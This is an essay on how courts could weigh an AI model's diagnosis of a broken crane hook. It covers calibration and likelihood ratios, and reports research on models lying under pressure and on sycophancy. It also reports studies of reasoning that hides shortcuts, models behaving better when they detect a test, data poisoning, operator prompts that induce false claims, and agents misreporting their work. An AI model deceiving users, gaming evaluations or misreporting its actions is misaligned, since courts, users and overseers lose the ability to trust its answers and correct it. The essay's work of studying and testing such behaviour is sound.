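Suppose a test shows that the model answers "corrosion" for 85% of hooks that did corrode and for 20% of hooks that broke for other reasons. The ratio of these rates is 0.85 ÷ 0.20 = 4.25. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of corrosion after hearing the answer equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the other evidence makes corrosion 30% likely, the odds beforehand are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.25 gives odds of 1.82, or a probability of about 65%.

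| Probability of corrosion on the other evidence | Probability after the model answers "corrosion" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18% |
| 19% | 50% |
| 30% | 65% |
| 82% | 95% |

In a civil case, then, the answer could be enough for the owner to prove corrosion on the balance of probabilities if the other evidence already made it more than about 19% likely. If the hook was nearly new and the load records show a gross overload, jurors might start with a probability of 5%, and the same answer would still leave it well below 50%. Courts do not attach a percentage to proof beyond reasonable doubt, but if the threshold were 95%, prosecutors would need other evidence that already made corrosion about 82% likely.

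The model's own 90% cannot replace this calculation, because it does not include the other evidence before the jury. Even the measured accuracy of the model's "corrosion" answers depends on the mix of cases in the test. In a test with 100 corroded hooks and 100 others, the model would answer "corrosion" 105 times and be right 85 times, or 81% of the time. With 20 corroded hooks and 180 others, it would answer "corrosion" 53 times and be right 17 times, or 32% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4.25 in both tests, so it is a better figure to bring to court, provided the hooks within each group are similar to the one in dispute.

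A model's answer is more informative when its confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Suppose a model examines 100 corroded hooks and 100 uncorroded ones. It answers "corrosion" with at least 90% confidence for 60 of the corroded hooks and 5 of the uncorroded ones, and with lower confidence for another 25 corroded hooks and 15 uncorroded ones. The high-confidence answer then has a likelihood ratio of 12, and the lower-confidence answer has a ratio of about 1.7. If the probability of corrosion was 30% beforehand, the first answer raises it to 84% and the second to only 42%. If the model attached 90% confidence to everything, every "corrosion" answer would have the same ratio of 4.25.

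Jurors could easily misuse these numbers. If a juror already thinks corrosion is likely because the photographs show rust, multiplying those odds by the ratio for a model that examined the same photographs would count the rust twice. The right ratio measures only what the model's answer adds to the evidence the jury already has, and it is harder to estimate. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case that depended on DNA, the English Court of Appeal disapproved of inviting jurors to work through Bayes' theorem. An expert can still tell jurors the two percentages behind the ratio, which are easier to understand and to challenge.

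### Where the percentage comes from

The model wrote the confidence percentage in the crane printout as part of its answer. A tester can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the answer, or from how often repeated runs give the same answer.

Training a model to please its raters can damage the calibration of its word probabilities, which engineers call token probabilities, even though these seem more objective than stated confidence because they come directly from the model's calculation. In 2023 OpenAI published a comparison, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Before that training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely, and afterwards they matched much less well. This comparison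 does not show how well calibrated a model released in 2026 is.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only that text. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token probabilities or stated percentages looked better calibrated. That may help explain why earlier comparisons of the two disagree.

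The choice between token probabilities and stated confidence may matter less with a capable model. On American medical questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports Brier scores for GPT-4o of 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. Smaller models did far worse, with scores as high as 0.42 for stated confidence. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities anyway.

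Checking whether a model gives the same answer across runs needs no special access, and courts may find such agreement persuasive, but a model can repeat a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. At least 80% of the runs agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often but was about as accurate. These models are now old, though a small check on three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence.

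The danger is greatest when a question has an obvious but wrong answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on medical problems that routine reasoning gets wrong, and the models' runs still agreed strongly despite low accuracy. Runs could similarly agree that rust broke a hook when the hook actually broke from overloading and rusted afterward.

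Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and a method that asks the model whether its proposed answer is true on 50 questions, and found no clear winner. Averaging the rankings from all three gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, compared with at least 0.30 for each alone. Fifty questions are too few to recommend the combined method to a court. Because the jury would see the stated percentage, the owner should test that percentage with the exact prompt that produced the printout.

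### Results for recent models

On some tests, the best models can state their confidence about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and physical reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random with 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several models that beat it.

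High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical questions, 100 in each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

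Averaged over all six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error by chance. But a threefold difference is a good reason not to rely on a model's overall ECE for a question in one narrow field.

On legal questions, models can also fail to recognize that none of the answers offered is correct. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings the court had attributed to a case it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right answer became "none of these". The six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna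 stated an average confidence of 91% in its wrong picks, and its ECE was 0.29.

Demir tested mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. But the crane owner's lawyer could make a mistake that resembles the test by leaving the right answer out of a question. If the prompt asks whether corrosion or overloading broke the hook, but a manufacturing defect did, the model may choose corrosion with high confidence.

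### Letting the model decline

As Kalai and colleagues argue, developers' tests encourage this behaviour by rewarding guesses over "I don't know". Ordinary scoring gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one, so the model gets 650 points by answering all 1,000 questions but only 320 by answering just the 400 on which it claims 90% confidence. For a 90% confidence threshold, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting nine points for each wrong answer. Those 400 answers would then earn 320 points and lose 720 for the 80 that are wrong, a total of −400, whereas declining every question would score zero. If 90% of the 400 answers were correct, the model would break even on them.

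Letting a model decline to answer can keep a wrong answer from reaching the jury, but the model may also decline when a right answer is available. Demir tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages where the right one wasn't listed, but it also declined in 26% of the passages where it was. Requiring two models to agree gave a better compromise. When Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, while the share sent to a person for review even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

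Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. One subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise declining to answer. When it launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reported a best score of 54, after the questions that had become too easy were removed. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%.

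A lawyer could easily misread that 4%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. If a model gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 5% of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that gets 60 right, gets 2 wrong and declines 38 has a rate of 5%, and 3% of its answers were wrong. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, but a court needs to know how often the answers a model gives are wrong.

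Other studies of hallucination measure different things. Demir cites a 2025 evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) counted only legal citations that do not exist, and found rates of about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of 2024 and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the best of 33 models almost never invented a citation even without a search tool, and all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero with one. Invented citations are therefore largely avoidable, but a search that confirms a statute exists cannot confirm a model's explanation of why a hook broke.

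A court should not assume that a newer version of a model is more cautious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

### Whether the test result carries over to this hook

The servicing firm's lawyer can object that a published calibration score, like a benchmark score, was measured on questions other than the one at issue. The research largely supports this objection.

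One reason is that calibration varies with the difficulty of the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several kinds of question and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones. When they had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance of success was under 10%. Parties usually settle obvious cases, so a hook that reaches trial is likely to be harder to diagnose than most. A score from easier questions would then overstate how well calibrated the model is on the hook.

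Researchers have seen similar failures when they set a rule for accepting answers on one task and applied it to another. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a rule designed to keep errors to 5% on arithmetic allowed 14.8% on word problems, though a rule set on the word problems allowed only 5.1% on arithmetic. *SCOPE* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, and a rule set to keep errors to 10% on an easier collection allowed as much as 20% on a harder one. A rule can also be too strict on a new task. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one collection of factual questions accepted no answers when applied to another.

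A model's confidence can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones when its percentages are inaccurate, as happened with the unsolved mathematics problems. But *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that on biomedical questions much harder than those used for calibration, AUROC fell to about 0.5, so confidence was almost no help in picking out the right answers. Only a test on hooks can show which result the crane case resembles.

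The owner could build on the test of 200 hooks from a crane-accident laboratory. To estimate the likelihood ratio, the tester needs about 100 hooks that broke from corrosion and 100 that broke for other reasons, including manufacturing defects. The tester should record every time the model refuses to answer. The set should also include hooks on which the first inspectors disagreed before the laboratory settled the cause, since those are most like the hook in court. If the tester uses some hooks to correct the model's percentages, the tester should check the corrected percentages on different hooks.

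The report should give the uncertainty as well as the ratio. If the model answers "corrosion" for 85 of the 100 corroded hooks and 20 of the 100 others, the ratio of 4.25 has a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 6.3. A jury starting at 30% would then end between 55% and 73%, which is above the civil standard even at the low end. The ratio of 12 for confident answers is much less certain, with an interval of about 5 to 29, because it depends on only five mistaken diagnoses. Testing more hooks that broke for other reasons would narrow that interval fastest.

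The firm's lawyer can still object that the court is deciding about one hook, and that a rate from 200 others proves nothing about it. That objection would also exclude breath tests and most medical diagnoses, which rely on results from other people. The lawyer would do better to identify something about this hook that could change the model's performance. Perhaps it spent years in sea air, and none of the 200 did. The tester would then need to repeat the test on hooks from harbour cranes. Until then, the jury can learn little about this hook from the 4.25.

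## Checking for deception, flattery and outside influence

The likelihood ratio from a test with neutral questions would not apply to the crane printout if the model's answer changed because the lawyer's prompt mentioned the client or because of an undisclosed system prompt.

### Error, dishonesty and belief

If the model mistakes a shadow in a photograph for a rust pit and answers "corrosion", a better photograph might fix the error. But if it answers "overloading" whenever a neutral user asks and "corrosion" when the user mentions working for the owner, a better photograph won't help, because the answer changes with the user's apparent stake in it.

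Calling this a lie assumes that the model has beliefs, and people disagree about whether language models do. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers a working definition, which treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The model lies if it makes a statement that contradicts this belief and intends someone to accept the statement as true. The researchers wrote scenarios, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false claim would plausibly mislead a reader, but they did not measure intent.

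A court could use this definition without deciding whether machines have minds, because it only requires comparing answers. Under the definition, DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Kalai's birthday, because its answers were inconsistent, so its wrong answers were errors rather than lies. The definition fails if a developer has trained a model to tell everyone that the developer's products never break. The model would pass as honest because it would give the same answer to a neutral question.

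### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark contains 1,500 examples. Each pairs a factual claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer falsely. The researchers also asked about the claim three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. A second model identified what each reply asserted, and a program compared the assertions. The automated result agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples they labelled by hand.

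Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a high accuracy score was no reason to expect honesty.

Later results vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for Meta's Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found scores of about 48 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a high score for GPT-5. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic report, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores may not be comparable, because testers can treat evasive replies differently. A model that evaded half the questions and answered the rest honestly would score 50%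 if evasions counted against it, but 100% if only lies did.

Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate for that model than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The model was more willing to follow system prompts that asked for claims it otherwise rejected, for example that the moon landing was fake. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but treated the requests as "low-harm". A model might treat a request to favour one side in a commercial lawsuit the same way.

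MASK counts only false assertions. A model that described every rust pit on the hook and left out the stretched steel would not have lied by this measure, but it could badly mislead the jury.

### Flattery

Sycophantic models often leave out arguments against the user's view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions to make, such as forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, and newer models did not tend to be more sycophantic.

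The chatbot still helped people answer more accurately on tasks with a correct answer, and users with opposite leanings ended up closer together than people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. But jurors can't make that allowance if they see only the model's answer and not what the lawyer told it. A lawyer can also steer a model without demanding a conclusion outright, as 3M's expert did in the Watson Grinding case, and mentioning the client may be enough.

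Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and that Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic than the company's earlier models. However, its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 defined sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. That definition might not cover a courteous answer that listed three signs of corrosion and only one of overloading.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause of an answer

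Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The owner's lawyer might offer this text to show that the model's answer depended only on the steel. The text would be good evidence only if it was faithful, meaning that the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes both to "Did corrosion rather than overloading break the hook?" and to "Did overloading rather than corrosion break the hook?" Each explanation could look convincing to someone who had not seen the other. The paper found that models trained to reason before answering were more faithful than others, but not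 entirely faithful.

Another method is to plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a more encouraging study, which found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning but tested only sycophantic hints. The review also notes that a model can appear faithful while omitting important factors.

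Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) analysed a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google did not use the run for any product, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

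A court should therefore give an admission in the reasoning much more weight than silence. If the text includes "the user represents the owner, so emphasise the rust", the servicing firm has strong grounds for attacking the answer. If no such sentence appears, that only weakly supports the answer. Suppose a judge starts with a 50% probability that the lawyer's role influenced the answer. If the model leaves out such influences 75% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the hints, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 43%.

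The judge should also ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning during training. Even without such training, a model may be able to control what it writes there. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it had tested, and took the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Models that recognise a test

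A model might also behave better in a test than when a lawyer uses it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 746 conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among each commercial developer's models, the newest scored highest.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others, which found little effect when reasoning models wrote that they were being tested. But a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a newer model. On a task that offered a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating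 that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls these results very tentative, and they come from only one task.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models by scoring transcripts of its behavioural tests for whether internal signs of test awareness appear connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such an apparent connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

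For the crane case, the tester should make the 200 test prompts look like the lawyer's own, with ordinary file names, incomplete records and no neat numbering. The tester can then repeat some of them with an added sentence saying that this is an evaluation. If the model diagnoses hooks more accurately with that sentence, its score may overstate how well it works in a real dispute. If the sentence makes no difference, that is reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have detected the test in both versions.

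### Influence by the operator or developer

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a group of MASK scenarios in which the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something false. The servicing firm could do this by instructing a customer assistant never to attribute a failure to poor maintenance. A tester can look for such instructions by asking the same model the same question through the developer interface, without the operator's prompt, and comparing the answers.

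This comparison would miss changes that the developer makes to the model or its interface. According to *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the June 2026 system card for those models, Anthropic limited their help with developing advanced language models by altering prompts or adjusting the model, without notifying the user, in about 0.03% of traffic. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refers to an "initial version" of these safeguards, so they may have changed since. They would not affect a question about a crane, but an expert in a lawsuit about AI development could encounter them without knowing.

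Tuning can also distort answers by accident. An April 2026 paper in *Nature*, listed in the references of *Pander Score* (2026), found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An operator who only wants a friendlier assistant might get one that agrees too readily.

Outsiders may influence a model by planting text where developers are likely to collect training data. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes output gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The experiment does not show that planting a false belief about crane hooks would be as easy, but a manufacturer that expected years of litigation would have a motive to try. Comparing the answers of models from different developers might expose the influence, unless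 the developers had all collected the same documents.

When someone sues a developer and a party asks the developer's model who was at fault, the model's answer could favour the developer. Anthropic tested a related bias by having Claude models grade the same bad behaviour while telling them either that Claude or that another company's model was responsible. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10. That bias is small, and the test involved grading transcripts, not judging legal fault. A tester can check for a larger bias in a particular case by changing only the company's name. The same method can detect political slant, which matters more when a legislator cites a model.

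### A model's account of its own actions

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation of its answer did not match how it had calculated it. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

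Models may have limited access to their internal states. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers inserted the pattern for a particular concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, correctly detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is too low a rate for a court to rely on. Mythos 5.1 often output warnings that it might describe its circumstances positively only because of its training. These warnings are sensible, but training could have produced them too.

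Reports of visible actions are easier to check. Digital Applied (2026), a technology agency, cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made real shortcuts look like grading mistakes.

Suppose the servicing firm used an AI agent, a model that can open files and carry out tasks, to review its inspection photographs. If the agent's summary includes "all 60 photographs reviewed", the owner's lawyer should ask for the log of files the agent opened. The log could show that the agent opened only 12. The agent's later explanation for skipping the other 48 would be much weaker evidence than the log.

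### Changing who asks about the hook

A tester can measure how much the crane answer depends on the person asking. The tester prepares four versions of the prompt with identical photographs and records, and runs each 100 times in new conversations. The first version is neutral and contains nothing about the user. In the second, the user represents the owner, who wants to prove corrosion, and in the third, the servicing firm, which wants to prove overloading. In the fourth, the user again represents the owner, who is now claiming on an insurance policy that covers overloading and excludes corrosion.

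The added sentences must not contain evidence about the hook. "Our metallurgist found corrosion" would give the model a legitimate reason to change its answer, but "I represent the owner" would not.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Who is asking | "Corrosion" answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neutral user | 62 |
| Owner, who wants corrosion | 88 |
| Servicing firm, which wants overloading | 41 |
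| Owner, who wants overloading | 45 |

Changing the user from the owner to the firm moves the answer by 47 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 35 to 59. The hook is the same in every run, so something other than the steel is changing the answer. The last row suggests that it is the user's interest rather than the word "owner", because when the owner wanted overloading, the model no longer favoured corrosion.

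The tester should also compare the average stated confidence and count the signs of corrosion and of overloading that each answer mentions. The model might answer "corrosion" to everyone but mention the overload records only to the firm.

This test shows that the answer depends on who asks, but not which answer is right. To find out which is right, the tester can repeat the test on the 200 hooks whose causes a laboratory has established. Suppose the repeated test gives these rates.

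| Who is asking | "Corrosion" when corrosion was the cause | "Corrosion" when it was not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of corrosion, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 85% | 20% | 4.25 | 65% |
| Owner | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 40% |
| Servicing firm | 60% | 5% | 12 | 84% |

If the owner's lawyer mentioned the client in the prompt, the relevant ratio is 1.6, and the printout is far from enough to make corrosion more likely than not. The same answer to the firm's lawyer would be much stronger evidence, because when the user wants a different answer, the model rarely gives corrosion as the cause unless it was. The owner would do best to discard the original printout, run the neutral prompt under an agreed plan and report every answer.

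Both sides can run this test, since it requires only access to the model and some hooks with known causes. Its main weakness is that it detects only the influences the tester thinks to vary. If the system prompt favours overloading whoever asks, all four versions may shift together, and the tester would have to remove or change the system prompt to see that.

### Reading a model's internal activity

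Some researchers look for deception in the numbers a model computes while it writes. They record these numbers for answers they have labelled honest or deceptive, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two. In 2025 Apollo Research reported that a probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in its tests, at a threshold that also flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. Apollo still judged the method insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

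Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did this to the same Llama model and raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, though the gains were smaller on some types of question, such as those about statistics. This is good evidence that the activity affects honesty. But it would not show that the crane answer was honest, because changing the activity produces a different answer from the one on the printout.

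A probe trained on staged lies may not detect deception in general. The crane owner would need to show that it works on one-sided diagnoses of broken metal. The tester would first have to generate those diagnoses, using something like the four prompts above. In Anthropic's method for detecting test awareness, an investigator interprets the internal readings and a judge then scores them, which adds further chances for error. Each step would need its own error rate before a court could assess it under Rule 702.

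Another obstacle is that, as Li and colleagues note, outsiders can't examine the internals of closed commercial models. The developer could run the probe itself, but the servicing firm would have to take the result on trust, which would be plainly unfair in a suit against the developer. With an open model, both sides' experts could run the probe on the same saved prompt.

A probe might soon be useful for challenging an answer. If a validated probe gave a strong sign of deception, the judge would have good reason to demand more evidence or exclude the printout. A reading that showed no deception would help the owner much less, because even a perfect lie detector would not flag a model that had mistaken a shadow for rust.

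## How the other side can challenge the statement, and what jurors make of it

The servicing firm thinks overloading broke the hook. To show a jury why the model's answer is unreliable, the firm's lawyer has to learn what the owner's lawyer typed, run the same prompt on the same model, and add the load records to see whether the answer changes. The owner holds some of what the firm needs, and the AI company holds much of the rest.

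### What the opponent needs

| What the firm needs | Who has it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the owner will use the answer | The owner | Federal civil rules may let the owner wait until 30 days before trial to list the printout as an exhibit. |
| The prompts, attachments and every run | The owner | The owner may claim that they are privileged. |
| The system prompt | The AI company | The company may call it a trade secret. |
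| Access to the same version of the model | The AI company | The company may have changed or withdrawn it. |
| Results on broken hooks with known causes | The owner, or nobody | Published scores come from other tasks. |
| An expert who can run tests and explain them | The firm must hire one | Cost |

The notice clause in proposed Rule 707 would help with the first item, but it is only a draft. The firm would have to subpoena the AI company, which is not a party to the suit, to get the system prompt. A federal judge can refuse to enforce a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or exposes a trade secret, though a protective order limiting who may read a document is usually enough to protect the secret. The owner's lawyer could avoid the problem by using a developer interface and writing the system prompt.

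Running the prompt a few hundred times costs little, but collecting hooks with known causes and paying someone to explain the results costs much more. A manager charged with manslaughter may not be able to afford that. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court required states to provide a psychiatrist for a poor defendant whose sanity was a serious issue, but courts have disagreed about how far that right extends to other experts.

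### Roth's safeguards and a model that can disappear

In *Machine Testimony*, Roth sets out possible safeguards for machine sources, modelled on those for human witnesses. Roth wants to give jurors the context they need to judge a machine's output. Welton's similar list includes disclosure of source code, wider discovery (the pretrial exchange of information) and access to the machine.

Some of her safeguards apply before the machine gives an answer. For example, a public committee could set the assumptions that forensic software uses, or an opponent's representative could watch the operator enter the data. Nobody can write a protocol for every question a chatbot might receive, but the owner's lawyer could easily invite the firm's lawyer to watch the runs.

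Roth would also let the opponent test the machine before trial by entering different assumptions and seeing what it outputs. She thinks this might matter as much as reading the source code, the instructions programmers write. For a language model it surely matters more, because reading the code would not explain why the model gave its answer.

The Jencks Act makes federal prosecutors hand over a witness's earlier statements after the witness testifies, and another safeguard would extend it to a machine's earlier runs. Roth compares those runs to photographs of an accident scene. If a party took several and showed the court only the best one, the opponent should get the others. At least two federal appeals courts have rejected Jencks Act claims to computer output, so prosecutors may not have to disclose earlier runs under the Act.

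English prosecutors have a broader duty to disclose. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) describes it as covering material from the investigation that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or helping the defence. If police ran the hook prompt 20 times and three answers gave overloading as the cause, the defence should receive those three.

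The other side may lose access to a hosted model. In a 1975 tax prosecution that Roth describes, the defendant asked for the tax authority's earlier lists of people who had supposedly not filed returns, to check whether its computer had made mistakes. The court refused, partly because his expert could test the system directly. That reasoning fails if the AI company has since replaced the model, because testing the new version does not show how the old one behaved.

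The parties should therefore agree on a testing period as soon as the owner gives notice. If the company withdraws the model before the firm has had a fair chance to test it, the judge should normally exclude the answer. The owner should bear this risk, even if they did nothing wrong, because they chose the model and could have used an open one, whose files both sides can keep. The judge should be less willing to exclude the answer if the firm had months to run its tests and did nothing.

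### What access to forensic software has revealed

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to DNA from a fatal shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers asked for the source code, and the trial judge refused. An appeals court reversed that decision and granted access under a protective order. It considered how specific the request was, whether the court could protect the company's secrets, and the reasons for the request, including support from the defence's experts.

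A reviewer can find important faults in a program without understanding every line. This matters for long programs such as TrueAllele, which has about 170,000 lines of code. Its creator had argued that reading them all would take eight and a half years. Roth describes an expert's review of the code in the Alcotest, a breath tester that New Jersey police used. The expert found 19,500 errors and believed that nine could affect a reading. A reviewing court did not exclude the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had produced a false reading. The state's Supreme Court nevertheless cited the errors when it required changes to the program.

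The prosecution of Nick Hillary shows why an opponent also needs to know about earlier runs. The program TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match between Hillary and DNA from under a murdered boy's fingernail. A new district attorney then had the data analysed with another program, STRmix, which calculated that the data were 300,000 times more likely if Hillary was a contributor than if a random person was. The judge excluded that result because the state laboratory had not completed the validation studies that New York required, and Hillary was acquitted.

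Roth suggests that courts could require a second machine to agree before prosecutors rely on some kinds of output. Such a rule would have ended Hillary's case before trial. It would offer less protection with language models, since two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake. It could also encourage prosecutors to try several models until two agreed, unless they had to disclose every attempt.

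### Whether the prompts are privileged

The owner's lawyer may refuse to hand over the other runs, citing attorney–client privilege or the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, especially a lawyer's thinking. BJCL compares two federal rulings from February 2026 that reached opposite results about conversations with chatbots.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment discrimination suit had used ChatGPT, and her former employer demanded all information about her use of AI. The court denied the demand, treating ChatGPT as a drafting tool and the conversations as a record of her own thinking. In *United States v. Heppner*, the court did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude. He had not used it at his lawyer's request, and Anthropic's terms allowed the company to collect his prompts and Claude's responses.

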